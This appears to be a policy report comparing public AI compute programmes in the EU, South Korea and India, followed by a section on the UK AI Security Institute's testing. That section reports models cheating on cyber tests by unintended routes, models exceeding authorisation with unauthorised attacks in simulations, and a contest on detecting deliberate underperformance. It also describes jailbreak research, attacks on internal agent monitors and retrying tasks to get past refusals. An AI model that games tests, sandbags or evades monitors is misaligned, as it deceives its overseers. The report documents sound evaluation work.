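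These estimates use the H100's release price of $34,000 and a Blackwell price of $35,000, the middle of the range that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave in 2024. They assume that chips make up three-fifths of a machine's total cost, as at Isambard-AI, and use the exchange rate of $1.13 to the euro that DW (2026) used when the call opened. For power, Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. A cabinet of 72 Blackwells needs about 130 kilowatts, or 1.8 kilowatts per chip. Cooling, storage and the wider network add an assumed 20 per cent.

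| | 100,000 H100s | 44,000 Blackwells | 100,000 Blackwells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | $3.4 billion | $1.6 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Whole machine | €5.0 billion | €2.3 billion | €5.2 billion |
| Power | 150 megawatts | 100 megawatts | 220 megawatts |

The Commission's estimate of at least €4–5 billion is much closer to the cost of 100,000 new chips than to the cheapest way of meeting the minimum. The funding rules also suggest spending on this scale, since a large site would need about €5.9 billion of computing equipment to receive the full €1 billion from the EU under the 17 per cent cap. EuroHPC is apparently budgeting for more than its own minimum, or for more expensive chips.

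Chips add far more than electricity to the cost of training AI in Europe, although Nandlall is right that European industrial electricity prices, about twice those in America, make every training run more expensive. At an assumed €100 per megawatt-hour, 100,000 Blackwell chips running constantly would use about €190 million of electricity a year. The machine itself would cost about €1 billion a year if its price were spread over five years. Halving the price of electricity would therefore cut the combined bill by only about 8 per cent.

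A gigafactory would be very large by current European standards but ordinary by American ones. xAI's Colossus needed about 300 megawatts in March 2025. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, is designed for about 1.2 gigawatts, more than five times as much as a gigafactory with 100,000 Blackwells. Private sites in Europe can be much smaller. Deutsche Telekom's AI data centre in Munich, which opened in February 2026, is expanding to 20 megawatts, according to Bernhard's *Ausverkauft*.

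### Can EuroHPC buy quickly enough?

EuroHPC expects a site to open within 18 months of signing a contract. *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (Euronews, 2026) gives mid-2028 as the target, which is now optimistic for the medium sites (Lot 1). If EuroHPC takes about two months to choose the winners and sign contracts, as it planned in June, the Lot 1 winners will sign in about April 2027 and have until October 2028 to open. That would be more than three and a half years after the InvestAI announcement, whereas Isambard-AI was running within two years of its funding.

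A large site's first phase of 40,000 H100 equivalents would have about a fifth of the computing power that Colossus had in March 2025. If the leading clusters keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the largest in mid-2028 will be about 100 times as powerful as that first phase and about 20 times as powerful as Colossus was. Expanding the site to 100,000 equivalents a year later would leave the ratio between it and the largest cluster about the same.

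EuroHPC's plan partly allows for the delay, since bidders need not buy today's chips and EuroHPC will review the technology, timing and price before phase two. Nandlall considers purchase commitments faster than grants, and EuroHPC did choose them. But most of the delay came earlier, from changing the regulation and getting 18 governments to commit money, which a different form of payment would not have avoided. Older chips also remain useful. Researchers still use Leonardo's A100s, which date from 2020. The delay does more harm to the aim of training frontier models. At the usual 40 per cent of theoretical speed, 40,000 H100 equivalents would take about a year to repeat Grok 4's training run. The full site would take almost five months, if no other customer used it during that time.

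### Who would use the sites, and where?

It is unclear whether European customers would fill the gigafactories. Deutsche Telekom's Munich centre is sold out, and board member Ferri Abolhassan told reporters that he could fill six or seven more floors. But a gigafactory would be five to eleven times as large, and Telekom has not decided to build one. Its chief executive, Tim Höttges, complained in November that public purchases would fill at most 10 to 15 per cent of a site's capacity, while operators would have to keep 60 per cent available for public users. He said his investors could not finance that.

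The first of Höttges's figures is plausible. The EU and the host country would together spend up to €400 million as buyers in phase one of a large site. That is about a fifth of the price of a machine with 40,000 Blackwells, and a smaller share of the full cost including the building, electricity and loans. The Commission replies that public money is supposed to start the investment and leave most of the financing to companies. It describes the EU and governments as an "anchor customer", whose guaranteed purchases make it easier for the operator to borrow and to attract other customers. This works only if the guaranteed purchases are large enough, and Telekom's hesitation suggests that they are too small for some bidders.

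Critics also complain that the EU spreads its money thinly to satisfy many governments. EuroHPC expects gigafactories in at least seven member states. Together the seven sites would have at least 600,000 H100 equivalents, three times the number of GPUs in Colossus. But no customer could use them as one machine, because chips that train a single model must exchange results constantly, and long distances slow that exchange. One group of five companies has proposed a single gigafactory with sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*).

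EuroHPC replies that governments will have no role in choosing winners. Independent experts and a financial institution will evaluate the bids, and at least one site in each bid must reach 75,000 processors. These rules should limit favouritism, but they cannot remove politics from the programme, because a country has to promise money before it can host a site, and the maximum of seven leaves room for many countries to win something. Spreading the chips across several sites has practical advantages. It is easier to find 150 megawatts in each of several places than a gigawatt in one, and the chips do not all have to be together to run finished models for customers.

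### Public money in private sites

Companies will run the gigafactories day to day, so the EU is relying on contract terms to protect its interests. In March 2026 the German AI association KI Bundesverband (2026) urged EuroHPC to reject any group in which a large non-European cloud provider held a dominant or controlling position. EuroHPC's June rules partly met this request. The lead company must be under European control, data must stay in the EU, and a body of Commission and government representatives must approve major changes of ownership. Operators that buy American chips must also follow American restrictions on how the chips are used.

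The rules for customers are looser. Open Future points out that an American cloud company may rent a large part of a site and keep control of the services it sells from there, which may fall outside the gigafactory's sovereignty conditions. EuroHPC argues that such customers help a new site cover its costs, and it requires operators that depend on a few large customers to set out a timetable for finding more European ones. This is a reasonable business plan, but the companies whose dominance worries the Commission could become the main users of a site that it helped to finance.

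Public users will be able to rely only on the computing time their governments have bought. In principle, each purchase contract will last no more than five years. When a contract ends, the government will have no machine to keep, although the chips will be old by then.

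## Chips bought by the state in South Korea and India

South Korea and India also rely on private companies to run publicly funded chips, but mostly in existing data centres rather than new sites as large as a gigafactory. The South Korean government pays domestic cloud companies to buy GPUs, then lends most of the chips to model developers, researchers and small firms. India's government gets companies to offer GPUs at a low hourly price and pays part of the user's bill.

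### South Korea's purchases

In early 2025 South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT planned to buy about 10,000 GPUs that year for a national AI computing centre, according to Silicon UK's *South Korea To Buy 10,000 GPUs For National AI Hub*. It eventually paid for more GPUs than planned and placed them with cloud companies. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver, Kakao, and NHN to Secure GPUs with 1.5 Trillion Won Budget* reported the first purchase, and Digital Today reported the second.

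| | July 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 1.46 trillion won ($1.1 billion) | 2.08 trillion won ($1.5 billion) |
| Companies | Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud, Kakao | Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS, Elice Group |
| Nvidia chips | 10,080 B200, 3,056 H200 | 7,688 B300, 2,016 Vera Rubin |
| Total | 13,136 | 9,704 |

The companies keep some of the chips for their own business. The government planned to use 2,296 of the 3,056 that Naver installed in the first round. In the second round it will use 6,376 of the 9,704 chips, and the companies will rent out the rest.

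The average price per chip nearly doubled between the two rounds, but the newer chips are much faster. The ministry counts the second batch as equal to about 19,000 B200s. If an H200 does a little under half the work of a B200, the state paid about 128 million won for each B200's worth of computing in 2025 and 109 million in 2026. By that estimate, computing became about 14 per cent cheaper in eleven months, even though the ministry complained of rising memory prices.

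Buying chips this way is quick. The second tender opened in March 2026, and the ministry expected the B300s to start running within the year and the Vera Rubins in the first half of 2027. The EU's gigafactories will take far longer, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to them because South Korea's 22,840 chips need only about 50 megawatts, spread over five companies.

In October 2025 NVIDIA (2025) announced that South Korea's government and companies would add more than 260,000 of its GPUs. This is the country's best-known figure, but only about 50,000 of those GPUs are the government's, and Samsung planned to install a similar number for its own use. The Asia Business Daily's *Baek Kyunghoon* reported that August that the science minister had already set a target of 50,000 by 2030. The two purchases cover a little under half of that target by number of chips.

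### How developers win free chips

Some of the loans are small. Small firms and start-ups can use 264 B200s for free through NHN Cloud, according to the OECD's *GPU provision measures under the National AI Project* (2026). The Korea Times (2026) reported that a group of 32 organisations led by Naver is due to receive up to 256 for ten months to build a cybersecurity model.

The largest loans go to teams in a competition that the ministry launched in June 2025 to produce a Korean model that performs at least 95 per cent as well as the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). The ministry began with five teams, and after each round it drops the weakest and lends the others more chips. In January 2026 it cut the teams led by Naver Cloud and NC AI, then added the start-up Motif Technologies. In August it cut Motif, leaving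 LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*).

The three survivors were promised about 1,000 B200s, apparently for each team, for the second half of 2026, up from around 768. 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*, reports that a ministry official valued the loan at about 40 billion won per team for six months. That is $6.80 per GPU hour if each team gets 1,000 chips, but more than $20 if the three teams share them. At 40 per cent of theoretical speed, 1,000 B200s could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in six months, which is more than three times the final training run of DeepSeek V3 but less than 3 per cent of Grok 4's.

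In the August round, the ministry gave up to 40 points for test results, 35 for experts' opinions and 25 for users' opinions. Of the 40 test points, 25 were for the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several standard tests of AI models. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that Motif's model scored 47 on this index, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. The ministry ranked Motif's model tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China.

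Motif lost because the ministry judged its model less usable. If officials converted the index in proportion, Motif's 16-point lead over LG was worth only 4 points out of 100, while the best and worst teams in the user ratings were 5 points apart. Motif objected and asked for detailed scores, but the same three teams were still competing in October. The scoring makes sense if the government wants models that Korean companies and ministries will use, but it fits poorly with the original aim of nearly matching the best models in the world.

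By September the government also had doubts about the competition. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon wanted to pursue a frontier model as well, and warned that the gap between countries with and without frontier AI could grow much wider. The ministry now plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in a separate project (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). This includes 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 Vera Rubin GPUs and 800 billion won for training data. Participating companies must match the investment. President Lee Jae Myung presented the money in his 2027 budget plan, alongside 21.3 trillion won for AI, chips and data centres (Stan, 2026, *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’*).

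The ministry's conversion of its June purchase implies that a Vera Rubin is equivalent to roughly four to six B200s. On that basis, the new cluster could repeat Grok 4's training run in about four to six months. The run could take longer, because the conversion may be based on the chips' speed at low-precision arithmetic, which suits running models better than training them.

The older competition will continue, with two finalists due in February 2027, a month before the frontier project starts. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubts that the competition still has a purpose, since companies and public bodies would probably choose a frontier model if one existed (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). Bae replies that many industries need cheaper, faster or more specialised models. Both could be right, but the government would then need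 to judge the existing teams on how well they serve those industries. It had not settled the scoring for the last round when it announced the August results.

### India's price list

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a five-year budget of ₹10,372 crore (103.72 billion rupees, or about $1.15 billion at 90 rupees to the dollar). The mission also houses India's AI safety institute, but more than 40 per cent of the budget goes to computing, according to an analysis cited in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026).

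The Ministry of Electronics and IT's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025) describes India's scheme for renting chips. Companies bid an hourly price for each type of chip. The lowest bidder joins an official list, and the others can join if they match its price. Eligible users then rent from a listed company, and the mission pays up to 40 per cent of the cost. The companies supply the chips, so the government need not buy or run them. The government has separately ordered a system of about 1.1 exaFLOPS for one of its data centres in Delhi.

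Start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies can apply. IndiaAI, the agency that runs the mission, automatically approves requests for fewer than 5,000 GPU hours. A committee considers larger requests once a month.

The scheme listed GPUs much faster than companies installed them. The list reached 34,333 GPUs in May 2025, according to the Ministry of Electronics and IT's *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025). Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission* found that only about half were in place that summer, and that two of the ten companies from the first round had deployed none. By March 2026 the list had grown to 38,231, according to *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). That February, Digital India's *India to Add 20,000 GPUs Beyond Existing 38,000* (2026) had promised another 20,000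 within weeks, but in October officials were still describing a bidding round for 10,000.

### A start-up's bill

A start-up that rents a server with eight H100s and runs it continuously for 25 days uses 4,800 GPU hours, just under the limit for automatic approval. IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users* lists the server at ₹1,224 an hour in March 2026, or ₹153 per chip. The January 2025 ministry release put the market price of an H100 at ₹480 an hour.

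| | Per GPU hour | Total bill |
|---|---|---|
| Market price, January 2025 | ₹480 | ₹2,304,000 ($25,600) |
| Scheme price without subsidy | ₹153 | ₹734,400 ($8,160) |
| Scheme price with 40 per cent subsidy | ₹92 | ₹440,640 ($4,900) |

In Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission* (2025), the minister quoted the same subsidised H100 price of ₹92 and an average of ₹65 for all chips. About five-sixths of the start-up's saving comes from the bidding and the rest from the subsidy. The true saving is probably smaller, because cloud companies often discount their published prices. The ministry's claim of an 88 per cent discount on eight-chip servers is even less convincing, because it relies on eight chips normally costing 23 times as much as one.

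IndiaAI's guide recommends this server for training models of 70 to 100 billion parameters. Training a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch on it would take almost six years, even with a fairly modest 20 tokens of text per parameter. In 25 days, the start-up could realistically adapt an existing open-weight model or train a small one.

Companies building large models get much more help. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reports that the government covers all of their computing costs. However, the article puts the subsidy for Sarvam AI, the best-known of these companies, at ₹98.68 crore on a bill of ₹246.71 crore, or 40 per cent. Some of the remaining support may be an investment. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reports that the government will take shares linked to the subsidised computing. A 1–2 per cent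 stake would be worth $15–30 million at Sarvam's valuation of $1.5 billion, compared with a total computing bill of about $27 million.

Sarvam's bill was for 4,096 H100s. At official rates, it would cover about six months of use, or 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is nearly twice what each Korean finalist can get from its current loan. Sarvam has released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. Other developers in the scheme have launched a speech model, a video generator and a family of multilingual models, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The government had selected 20 model proposals by August 2026, and the developers keep the intellectual property.

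### Are India's chips busy?

A senior official told Business Standard that "there is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now" (*Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms*, 2026). The government therefore agreed to let the companies sell computing time abroad at commercial rates.

Official figures support the complaint, although they are inconsistent. The government told parliament in August that it had approved 9.3 million GPU hours for 237 projects, which the listed chips could supply in about ten days. But Sarvam's project alone would have needed nearly 18 million hours, so the total must leave out some large projects or count the hours of whole servers rather than single chips. IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users* puts the total subsidy at ₹1,326 crore. Even if every user received only the 40 per cent rate, that would subsidise about 290 million hours at the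 average price of ₹115 in the early bidding, less than all 38,231 chips could supply in a year.

### Who controls each layer?

Neither country controls its chip supply, but both have much more control over the companies and models that use the chips.

| Layer | South Korea | India |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Mainly Nvidia | Nvidia, AMD and other American companies |
| Manufacture | Mainly TSMC in Taiwan, with Korean memory | Mainly TSMC in Taiwan |
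| Export permission | United States | United States |
| Cloud operation | Korean companies | Mostly Indian companies within the scheme |
| Software | Nvidia and open-source projects | Chip companies and open-source projects |
| Models | Korean developers | Indian developers |
| Electricity | Korean grid, using mostly imported fuel | Indian grid |

Nvidia had around 80 per cent of the world market for AI GPUs in 2025, according to *Sovereign AI in 2025* (Dale, 2025). South Korea has its own chip designers, including FuriosaAI, which is working with Upstage, but all 22,840 GPUs in the government's two purchases are Nvidia's. Manufacture is even more concentrated. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Digital India acknowledges that GPUs are "primarily manufactured in one country". South Korea does have some influence, because Samsung and SK Hynix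 make most of the fast memory that AI chips need.

The US government can restrict exports of American-designed chips even when a Taiwanese factory makes them. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that exempted South Korea from limits on chip imports but capped India's. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before most of it took effect. Countries that buy Chinese chips instead may still face US pressure. Dale reports that Malaysia announced a national AI system using Huawei chips in May 2025 and quickly backed out under American pressure.

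Chips already in Seoul or Mumbai would keep working if the United States refused to export more. The refusal would mainly matter when either country needed replacements or a faster generation, such as the Vera Rubins that South Korea expects in 2027. Services rented from American cloud companies could end much sooner, and CSET notes that these still support much of India's wider AI industry.

Software is harder to assign to a country. Developers write much of their code for Nvidia's programming tools, so switching to another company's chips can mean rewriting and retesting it. Nandlall also stresses the software that controls which chip runs each job and under which country's laws. American cloud companies have their own versions, but free open-source alternatives exist, and a government could help develop one for far less than a chip factory costs.

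Models are the easiest layer to keep, because once a Korean or Indian developer has a model's parameters on a local machine, no foreign supplier can withdraw them. Electricity is also largely under domestic control, although a country may struggle to provide enough. South Korea's planned 260,000 GPUs would need around 570 megawatts if each used as much power as a current Blackwell chip.

### How much independence should a country buy?

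People who want full control argue that a country is only as independent as its weakest layer. They can point to ASML, which is not allowed to sell its most advanced machines to China because of American pressure. China is also the best evidence that a country can respond by building every layer itself. Dale considers it arguably the only country with full AI sovereignty, strictly defined, since even the United States depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. But China's chips were still behind in 2025, despite its enormous home market and years of investment.

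In July 2026 India's cabinet approved ₹1.27 lakh crore (about $14 billion) for chip manufacturing, according to Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026). That is twelve times the budget of the IndiaAI Mission. Factories for the most advanced chips would still need ASML's machines, so full control of chip supply is a poor goal for either country in the next decade. It would mean paying more for worse chips and would probably slow the model developers that both governments want to help.

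A more practical approach is to control a few layers and rely on partners for the rest. Computer Weekly's *Davos 2026* (2026) reports that the World Economic Forum and the consultancy Bain call this "strategic interdependence". They point out that the United States and China attract about 65 per cent of global investment in AI, so smaller economies can't compete everywhere. Nandlall adds that governments should concentrate on bottlenecks they already control, and criticises those that pay for access to other countries' chips and call it sovereignty.

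South Korea's memory industry gives this argument some support, because Nvidia needs Korean suppliers too. Motif's model is also evidence that a small company can compete internationally using American chips. But advocates of partial independence have little evidence of what happens when a partner changes its mind. South Korea could threaten to withhold memory, but withholding it would reduce its own companies' sales, and the government might not be willing to do that. India controls no comparable bottleneck in the chip supply, so its position depends more on good relations with Washington.

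Others would spend less on chips and more on putting AI to use. CSET accepts that rapid adoption can matter more than sovereignty for countries behind the frontier. Sahdev, a physicist and columnist, would continue India's subsidies but spend any additional money on recording Indian languages and digitising archives. Sahdev argues that computing gets cheaper without India's help, while some languages are losing their last fluent speakers.

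South Korea paid less for computing in its second purchase than in its first, which supports Sahdev on prices, as does the low demand for India's chips. There is less evidence that spending on data or adoption would bring a better return. By August 2026, public institutions were using only 20 AI tools that came from the IndiaAI Mission's competitions, and nobody has compared the tools' benefits with those of subsidised computing. Countries that rely on cheap foreign models also need their suppliers to keep selling to them.

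South Korea has a fairly strong case for investing in a few layers, because it already has chipmakers, cloud companies and competitive model developers. India has more reason to find users for its existing chips before it adds others. Its government instead plans to buy five years of computing time on the next 10,000 GPUs and give it out as people apply. Buying all of that time at the average early price of ₹115 per GPU-hour would cost about ₹5,000 crore, nearly half of the mission's original budget.

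## The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute

Britain is spending much less on testing AI models than on computers to run them. The AI Security Institute (AISI) will get £240 million over the four financial years from April 2026, or about £60 million a year, according to DSIT's annual report and accounts (2026). The four-year total is less than a quarter of what the government has promised for expanding AIRR, and 0.4 per cent of DSIT's research budget for the same period. By mid-2026 AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, some of them before release, although it had no legal right to see any closed model.

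### A directorate without a law behind it

AISI is legally part of a ministry and describes itself as a directorate of DSIT, an internal division under the department's senior officials and ministers. No act of Parliament sets out its duties or guarantees its existence, so a minister can rename it, change its priorities or move it to another department without a vote. In October 2026 its website still listed it as part of DSIT, although AIRR had moved to BIST by then.

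AISI had two dozen researchers in early 2024, according to its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, and DSIT counted more than 100 technical staff two years later. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with bringing top technical talent into government despite paying less than private companies. It attracts recruits with early access to leading models, plenty of computing and a structure that lets it "operate like a startup".

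The £60 million budget could probably support higher pay. Employing 100 technical staff at £200,000 each a year, including pensions and overheads, would take up a third of it. The rest would have to cover other employees, contractors and grants. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn AISI against stretching its staff by becoming a research funder, but to some extent it already is one. In February 2026 AISI announced the first 60 grants of its Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as people intend. AISI and its partners had raised £27 million for the project.

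The Labour government changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" on 14 February 2025, according to the institute, though the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) dates the change to January. The institute's scope had included both safety and security since the UK government founded it, and it was publishing tests of hacking skills by May 2024. The OECD is therefore only partly right to describe the change as a broadening of the mandate to include cyber threats and hostile uses of AI. The government narrowed the work in one respect, announcing that the renamed institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

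AISI's research has changed less than its new name suggests. Since the renaming, it has studied topics outside security in the usual sense, including whether chatbots misinform voters, why they flatter their users and how much they speed up office work.

### Voluntary access

AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that only legislation could change this. It relies on voluntary agreements, and DSIT reports that AISI has them with all the major frontier developers. A developer can still withhold its next model, and AISI lost early access for 17 days in autumn 2026 after the White House asked American companies to hold back new models.

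AISI does not present this lack of power as a problem to solve. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, it wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It wants to develop good technical practice with the companies, and some of that practice could later become formal standards. It also warned that AI progress had outpaced several of the methods companies use to manage risk, and that dangers now arise earlier, while a model is still being developed.

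A voluntary arrangement helps testers get access. Developers have let AISI switch off their safety filters and examine models that nobody else outside the company could use. They might share less with inspectors who could fine them for what they found. But a tester who depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to soften bad news.

AISI has published many unfavourable results. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such reports are fairly good evidence that AISI does not suppress embarrassing results, although outsiders cannot know what it has chosen not to publish.

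### One evaluation from start to finish

The best-documented evaluations by the AI Security Institute (AISI) are its tests of hacking skill. Before testing a new closed model, AISI reaches an agreement on which version it will see, for how long and with which safeguards in place. AISI cannot test everything, so in its first year it concentrated on models likely to match or beat the best existing ones in general ability.

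Staff then choose which risks to examine. The main areas in 2024 were cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, the ability to act autonomously, the strength of safeguards, and effects on society. In some of these areas, a government tester can use national security information that a university or private firm does not have, which helps it judge which model abilities would be useful to a real attacker.

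Building the tests takes far longer than running them. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported spending thousands of hours on its first sets of tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the institute's two types of cyber tests. One is a set of 96 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. The other is the cyber range, a simulated computer network that the model must attack in many steps without human help.

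For comparisons with older models, AISI uses 70 of the short tasks and grades them by the experience a person would normally need.

| Level | Typical human experience in cybersecurity | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

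Each model gets five attempts at each task, 350 attempts in all, and can process up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI also gives each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each on "The Last Ones", a range with 32 steps and about 20 machines. A full run with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85, so ten would cost about $850, a small fraction of the cost of designing the range.

With a higher token limit, a model can try more approaches and recover from more mistakes. AISI found that raising the limits changed both the measured ability of models and the apparent speed of progress. When AISI later reran the short tasks with a limit 20 times as high, the open-weight models still matched the same closed models as before, which is some evidence that the lower limit had not distorted the comparison.

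A high score can also be misleading, because models sometimes reach an answer by a route the designers did not intend. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found this kind of cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Staff therefore have to read records of what the model did, using software to flag suspicious passages, before they treat a success as evidence of skill.

AISI grades tasks by the experience they require, which lets it compare models with people. A model that solves most practitioner tasks can do at least some of the work of a person with several years in the field. The comparison is rough. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete "The Last Ones", but it did not time experts on the whole range. There are only eight expert tasks, so solving one more on every attempt raises the score at that level by 12.5 percentage points. The simulated networks also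 lack active defenders, so success there does not prove that a model could break into a well-protected company.

In December 2025 the AI Security Institute reported that, in biology and chemistry, models were outperforming people with PhD-level expertise at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment had failed. It also found that models completed more than 40 per cent of software tasks that take a person about an hour, up from less than 5 per cent in late 2023.

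AISI gives the developer details of any weaknesses it finds and informs the government about the wider risk. It works on cyber security with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that helps organisations defend their computers. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured. AISI writes that these results prompted international warnings to prepare. The NCSC has urged organisations to improve their basic security, which they can do whether or not a developer delays a model.

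The last step is to decide what to publish. A full account of a test helps other researchers check the result, but it may also help criminals, and developers could train their next model on the questions. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's AI safety institute has argued for being as open as possible about a test's purpose and method while keeping dangerous data and successful attacks private. AISI similarly publishes summaries of its cyber tests with scores and token limits but not the full solutions.

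### What each kind of access reveals

The same model can look safe or dangerous depending on what its developer lets testers do.

| Access | What testers can do | What they can learn | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | Send requests as a customer would | What users could get from the model and how well its safeguards hold | Dangerous abilities behind a refusal |
| Reduced safeguards | Send requests with some or all protections off | The most the model can do | How risky the public product is |
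| Model internals | Inspect or change the parameters and record the calculations behind an answer | Whether the model is hiding an ability and whether further training would remove its safeguards | Anything in the calculations that researchers cannot yet interpret |

Ordinary access is enough to find many weaknesses in safeguards. In February 2026 AISI published an automated method for finding "universal jailbreaks", phrasings that get round a model's protections on many topics, and it worked against the best-defended systems. But if the protections hold, testers with ordinary access cannot tell whether the model lacks a dangerous skill or has refused to use it. The difference matters because an attacker may later get past the protections or steal a copy of the model.

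Testing models with reduced safeguards removes much of that doubt. Many developers run classifiers, which are separate programs that watch a conversation and block dangerous material. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that AISI can switch these off as a trusted partner, which lets it measure the model's underlying ability. The model may still refuse because its developer trained it to. When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some hacking tasks, AISI got past the refusals by retrying the tasks a few times.

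Access to a model's internals is potentially the most informative kind, especially if the model may be deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI organised a contest in which one team trained models to hide abilities and another tried to catch them using ten detection methods. Testers who saw only the answers failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Methods that examined the internals looked more promising at first, but they raised false alarms. Training the model a little further on correct answers often brought out the hidden ability, but testers can do this only if they can change the model.

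Developers of closed models have good reason to guard the parameters, because anyone who copied them could run the model without restrictions. Much research on model internals therefore uses open-weight models, which AISI's Model Transparency team can study on public computers. This research is useful for developing methods, but those methods may not work on larger closed models.

AISI has also begun to test the systems around the models. In July 2026 it published early lessons from attacking the monitors that frontier companies use internally to watch their own AI agents. AISI could not have reached those monitors through a customer interface, so this work depends even more on the companies' cooperation.

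### Inspect and the spread of AISI's methods

AISI runs its tests with Inspect, a software framework it released in spring 2024 for anyone to use and modify. An Inspect test has three main parts: a set of tasks, a procedure for getting the model to attempt them, and a method of scoring the results. The procedure may give the model tools, such as a command line, and let it work through many steps. The score may come from a fixed rule, such as whether the model found a hidden password, or from another AI model that grades a written answer. Inspect records each attempt so staff can check how the model reached its result.

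With Inspect, researchers can run the same test on a different model by changing little more than the model's name, which makes it useful to governments that could not build such software from scratch. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes use it, as do independent evaluators, including some in the United States. AISI has added dozens of ready-made tests and tools for isolating agents from other computers. In June 2026 AISI published an "Engineering Playbook" that describes the rest of its testing software in five layers and can serve as a template for other organisations.

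Cavanaugh and Camilleri hope that Inspect will become the industry standard, partly because it would lower costs for new British testing firms. A shared framework would make results easier to compare, but two teams can still get different results on the same tasks if they use different instructions, token limits or scoring rules. AISI and its foreign counterparts agreed their first joint guidance on these choices in July 2026.

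### What developers have changed

In September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI described their work with AISI and the American testing centre. AISI's specialists in attacking AI models worked with the companies to find weaknesses and strengthen safeguards. OpenAI said AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse. OpenAI responded with engineering fixes, changes to how it enforced its policies, and further training for its filters. Anthropic said government testers had found a way to disguise harmful exchanges so that its filters missed them. The company redesigned the safeguards instead of patching that one flaw.

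These are the clearest public cases of AISI's tests changing a product. Anthropic and OpenAI reported them and chose what to disclose, but they had little reason to invent weaknesses in their own safeguards. They also had good reason to want the changes. A finding that called for a long and expensive delay would put much more strain on a voluntary agreement.

### How far open-weight models trail

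Developers cannot recall an open-weight model, so once a closed model is released, defenders have until the release of an equally capable open-weight model to prepare.

AISI tested two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for the closed model that had performed about as well. It then counted the months between their releases.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed models | Gap |
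|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | "The Last Ones" | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | "The Last Ones" | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | At least 7 months |

AISI's main finding, a gap of 4 to 7 months, refers to GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two models. In unpublished tests of models released between January and September 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. AISI considers the short tasks better evidence than the ranges because it has many more short tasks. It did little to improve the open-weight models' performance in the tests, so their true gap may be slightly smaller.

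The open-weight models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full run on the range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for either Opus model. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, although extra attempts help little at a step the model cannot solve.

Open-weight models may not always catch up within seven months. The closed models in the comparison came out between September 2025 and February 2026, before the large jump AISI measured in April. AISI can measure the gap to the April models only once an open-weight model matches them.

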